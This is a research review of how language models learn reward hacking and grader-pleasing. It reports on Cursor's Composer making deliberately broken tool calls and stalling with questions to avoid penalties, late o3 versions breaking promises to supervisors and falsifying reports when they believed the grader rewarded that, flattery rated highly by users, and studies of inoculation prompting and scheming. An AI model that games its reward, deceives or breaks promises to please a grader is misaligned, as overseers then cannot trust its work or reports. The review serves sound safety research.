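Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test of how much user reactions matter. The team trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a "Love" reaction, a heart that about one message in a thousand receives. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. The weights on rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

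| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on Love reactions made replies more cheerful, with almost no change in length. Users tend to leave this reaction, a heart, as they close a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy trained with the largest weight on Love therefore sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even to people who had given no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

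Because only the weight changed, this is much stronger evidence about user reactions than the GPT-4o case. The side effects were also much milder than in Williams and colleagues' simulations, perhaps partly because Meta kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. But Han and colleagues mostly report averages, and harm to 2 percent of users would not show up in those. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where it is most important to check for such harm.

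Users of coding tools can often see more of the result before they react. The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do after it responds, and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in a live comparison this training raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

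Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad score. At first the system discarded any example in which the model made a broken tool call, so the model began making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20 percent chance of success earns an average of −0.6, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Later the model put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. The team began counting broken calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

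Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate it for long. This is plausible for code that has to run, but less reassuring for flattery, which early users of the GPT-4o update seemed to like. A user's next message may be more informative than a rating, since a complaint often explains what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on such follow-up messages without ratings or a reward model, and reports better instruction-following after training on real conversations. But users usually send these messages before they have acted on the advice, so the messages, like immediate ratings, come too early to show whether it worked.

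Evidence from conversations with Anthropic's Claude suggests that some real users behave like the susceptible ones in the simulations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

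This is a correlation among people who chose to leave a rating, and Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. In some conversations, though, users came back and expressed regret about sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them. One wrote that "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up on the original draft would have trained a reward model to score it highly.

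## Experiments on training instructions and on pleasing the grader

A designer can change what a model is told about its task without changing how its outputs are scored. Models trained on the same outputs under different instructions can learn different habits. They may also form beliefs about who is scoring them and act on those beliefs.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

In 2025, two teams discovered that they were testing the same idea and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. The designer asks for an unwanted trait in the training prompts, then drops the request after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems so that all of them were correct, in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 to use both Spanish and capitals, even in response to unrelated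 chat prompts. In another run, the team put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When they tested the model without that sentence, it almost never wrote in Spanish but still often used capitals. Asking for capitals instead during training reversed this result.

The method also works when the two traits never occur in the same answer. After training on an even mix of Spanish and French answers, the model replied in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When only the Spanish half of the data included the instruction, the model reliably replied in French.

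Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest where the model found the training answer unlikely. Suppose the model can answer in English or Spanish, the training answer is in Spanish, and p is the probability of Spanish. The loss is −log p, and the push on the log-odds of Spanish is proportional to 1 − p. Without the instruction, p might be 0.001, so the loss is 6.9 and the push is 0.999. With it, p might be 0.95, so the loss and the push are both 0.05, and the push is a twentieth as strong. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising and training still pushes towards them at full strength.

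One of their experiments supports this explanation. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. "You are Bob" now suppressed Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, although it doesn't mention a language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, which the explanation doesn't account for.

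This matters in practice because fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it more harmful in general, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect when the training data contained insecure code, reward hacking, or strange but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos". The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a similarly worded instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code gave no protection, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

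### Finding an instruction that works

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cheating. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on programming answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. For example, if the test expected 6 for an input of 3, the function might just return 6. In the inoculated runs, they prompted the model for code that "should only work on the provided test case", or used similar wording.

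With two of the four instructions tested, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, although every answer it had trained on was a cheat. It had probably learned to follow requests and write valid Python without learning to cheat by default. Irrelevant instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

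Wichers and colleagues also looked for a way to choose an instruction in advance. They measured how much of the unwanted behaviour each candidate produced before training, and compared this with how well it protected the model during training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the Qwen 2 model never cheated when asked to, yet the instructions still protected it. This counts slightly against the idea that inoculation works by making the trait less surprising. But an instruction could make cheating much more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a test.

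The method has several other weaknesses:

- **Sensitivity to wording:** In a task about agreeing with a user's mathematics, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.
- **Obedience to bad requests:** Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.
- **Longer training:** Early experiments suggest that the protection weakens as training continues.
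- **Foresight:** The designer has to know which behaviour to ask for.

Both teams tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, so a request to cheat also makes cheating more common in the training data. One way to avoid this is to generate answers with the ordinary prompt and then update the model as if the prompt had asked for the cheat. Wichers and colleagues left this for future work. Tan and colleagues mention a related method, recontextualization, that reduced cheating in reinforcement learning.

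### A trait that comes back

Inoculation may hide a trait rather than prevent the model from learning it. Tan and colleagues could still get misaligned answers from their inoculated models with some system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also misbehaved under a variety of system prompts, including a harmless request to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in the reply.

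We would expect this if the model had learned to misbehave under certain kinds of instruction. Every inoculated example contained the same instruction, so training did little to determine how similar another prompt had to be to have the same effect. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with its default prompt will therefore overestimate how much of the trait has disappeared.

### Permission to cheat

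Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved worse in other settings, but less so when they were told during training that the cheating was acceptable.

If the prompt asks for a working program, a model that tampers with the tests earns its reward by going against what the developers asked for, and training may then strengthen a general willingness to do that. If the prompt permits tampering, the same code is compatible with following instructions. Højmark and colleagues similarly describe giving permission as narrowing the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour. They consider it only a partial remedy because of the hidden misbehaviour that *Conditional misalignment* describes. Permission also leaves the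 faulty score in place, so it is most useful when a developer can't fix the tests or doesn't know how to.

### Planting beliefs about the grader

A model that has learned to cheat may also have learned a more general habit, such as doing whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking, and they test for it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

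Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simplest, but capable models often recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, did so and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. The team therefore instilled beliefs about the grader by fine-tuning each model on invented articles, memos and training manuals, about 4,600 for each imagined world. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

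At first, the researchers changed one belief at a time, which didn't work. One test model had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When documents taught it that European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that follows the grader's preference might similarly be guessing that users share it. So the team planted two conflicting beliefs at once. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers double quotation marks and the leadership prefers single ones, and in the other copy the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

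logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

where the rate is how often the model's code has the feature, and logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure from being squeezed when a feature is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the team trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its preference less firmly, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader. The method is therefore better at detecting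 changes in a model than at ranking the parties it favours.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the run, the models increasingly favoured the grader over users, leadership and European law, although the rise was weaker and less certain on some tasks. Their preferences among the other three parties changed much less, so later versions had not just become more responsive to anyone's wishes.

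In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the coding task only by using it. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership demanded honesty, and the other set stated the reverse. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards honesty | Grader rewards finishing the task |
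|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 24% | 40% |
| Late version of o3 | 9% | 87% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late version often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. It also falsified regulatory reports much more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the early version showed only a small difference.

The late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87 percent even before reading any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not create the dishonesty, though the opposite belief nearly removed it. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking among the early version's copies, probably because both contained long discussions of honesty. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

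Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning on programming problems. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned more than how to edit them. This fits Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat has wider effects, although responding more to the grader's code-style preferences is a much milder change than general misbehaviour.

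The comparison between versions is fairly strong evidence that behaviour came to depend more on beliefs about the grader. The team checked other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and none explained the change well. But the o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on documents may change a model in unintended ways. A lack of effect would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to recall the planted belief.

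### How unrewarded traits spread

The o3 results don't explain why reward-seeking increased. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a general account of how traits spread that a reward doesn't target. They give each output a score s for a trait, such as 1 for a confident tone and 0 otherwise. The weight ω is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that is visible in the text, the change in its average level is

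change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. (A second term matters if the score of an unchanged output can itself change, as it can when researchers measure a trait inside the network.)

Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers are correct and confident, 10 percent are correct and hesitant, 10 percent are wrong and confident, and 40 percent are wrong and hesitant. An update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share of confident answers rises from 50 percent to 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 56 percent, although the reward did not depend on tone. If confidence had been equally common among correct and wrong answers, the share would have stayed at 50 percent.

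Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a Qwen model with 500 million parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10 to 90 percent across runs. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change.

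In this case, following suggestions probably helped the model earn the reward, whereas the confident tone in the example above merely accompanied correct answers. The model was small, and on a question with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats a random guess. The equation can't distinguish the two cases. It also needs the probabilities from after the update, so it accounts for a change that has already happened. Predicting a change would require knowing in advance which outputs training will favour.

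Trait Selection Decomposition is a separate framework for identifying the training pressures behind such changes. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They want to replace verbal arguments about why a trait should spread with quantities that researchers can measure and compare. They tested the framework on several training set-ups and models. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

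Suppose, as a simplification, that each update multiplies the odds of any strategy that works in the current environment by 1.1. A trick that works in only one environment starts out 20 times as common as the general strategy of finding out what the grader checks. After 100 updates in that environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 20 times as common. If the 100 updates are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, ten updates raise each trick's odds 2.6-fold, while all 100 raise the general strategy's odds, almost 14,000-fold in total.

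The same calculation applies to doing what the developers intend, which also earns reward in every environment where the scoring is sound. Varied environments favour both of these general strategies over local tricks, but flaws in the scoring would favour seeking reward over following the developers' intentions.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion about variety with a toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward can be very rare at first and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The o3 run can't test this prediction, because its four versions differed in how long they had trained, not in how varied their training was. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on few environments and others on many, and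 then plant conflicting beliefs in each.

### Is reward the goal?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect trained models to value reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer that gets reward for eating pizza would take the reward and skip the pizza if it could.

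Turner's reasoning starts from the fact that reward in training strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example, based on Turner's essay, of an AI that collects rubbish. The AI might contain a computation that detects rubbish in the centre of its view and triggers a grabbing movement. Reward can make this computation more influential even if nothing in the AI represents reward.

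In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement depends partly on the algorithm, because a program that plans by calculating the reward of each possible action literally aims at reward, while a policy trained with PPO can write a summary without that calculation.

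Several of the findings fit Turner's account well. Inoculation leaves the training answers unchanged but alters which tendencies the model learns from them, so knowing which behaviours training reinforced isn't enough to predict what the model will do. The arithmetic model learned to follow suggestions, and still followed them when they were wrong and doing so would have earned no reward. Turner also distinguishes ordinary reward hacking from valuing reward. Hard-coding test answers is an unintended way to solve the task, and a model can learn to do it without valuing the score itself.

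The late version of o3 is harder to reconcile with his prediction. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke its promise in only 9 percent of cases. It usually gave up the task to do what it thought would score well, which resembles Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The documents' emphasis on honesty may have contributed to this. The coding styles are a useful second check because the choice of quotation marks has no moral weight and doesn't affect whether a program works. The grader's preference had a growing influence there too.

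Evidence from another model supports the same conclusion. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that suppressing an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model therefore seems to have earned reward partly by representing the grader.

These results are compatible with Turner's account of how reward works. "Do what the grader rewards" may be a computation that training strengthened because it often led to reward, just as rewarding rubbish collection strengthened grabbing. His prediction that models won't come to seek reward looks weaker for language models, which are trained on text about graders before reinforcement learning begins.

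Even if a model responds strongly to beliefs about the grader, we can't tell from that why it does. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek high scores to protect another goal from being trained away, as in the scheming that Carlsmith describes. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research says current models are more likely to be seeking the grader's approval than pursuing a hidden long-term goal. But he warns that a model with such a goal could behave exactly like one that is merely cheating on a test.

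To try to separate the two motives, the documents could also say that the grader still scores every answer but that nobody uses the scores to train the model. If the model kept following the grader, it would probably be attached to approval itself or acting from habit. If it stopped, it might have been trying to avoid changes to its goals. Either result would apply only to the kind of task tested, because a model may think about graders when a coding problem resembles its training but ignore them in ordinary conversation.
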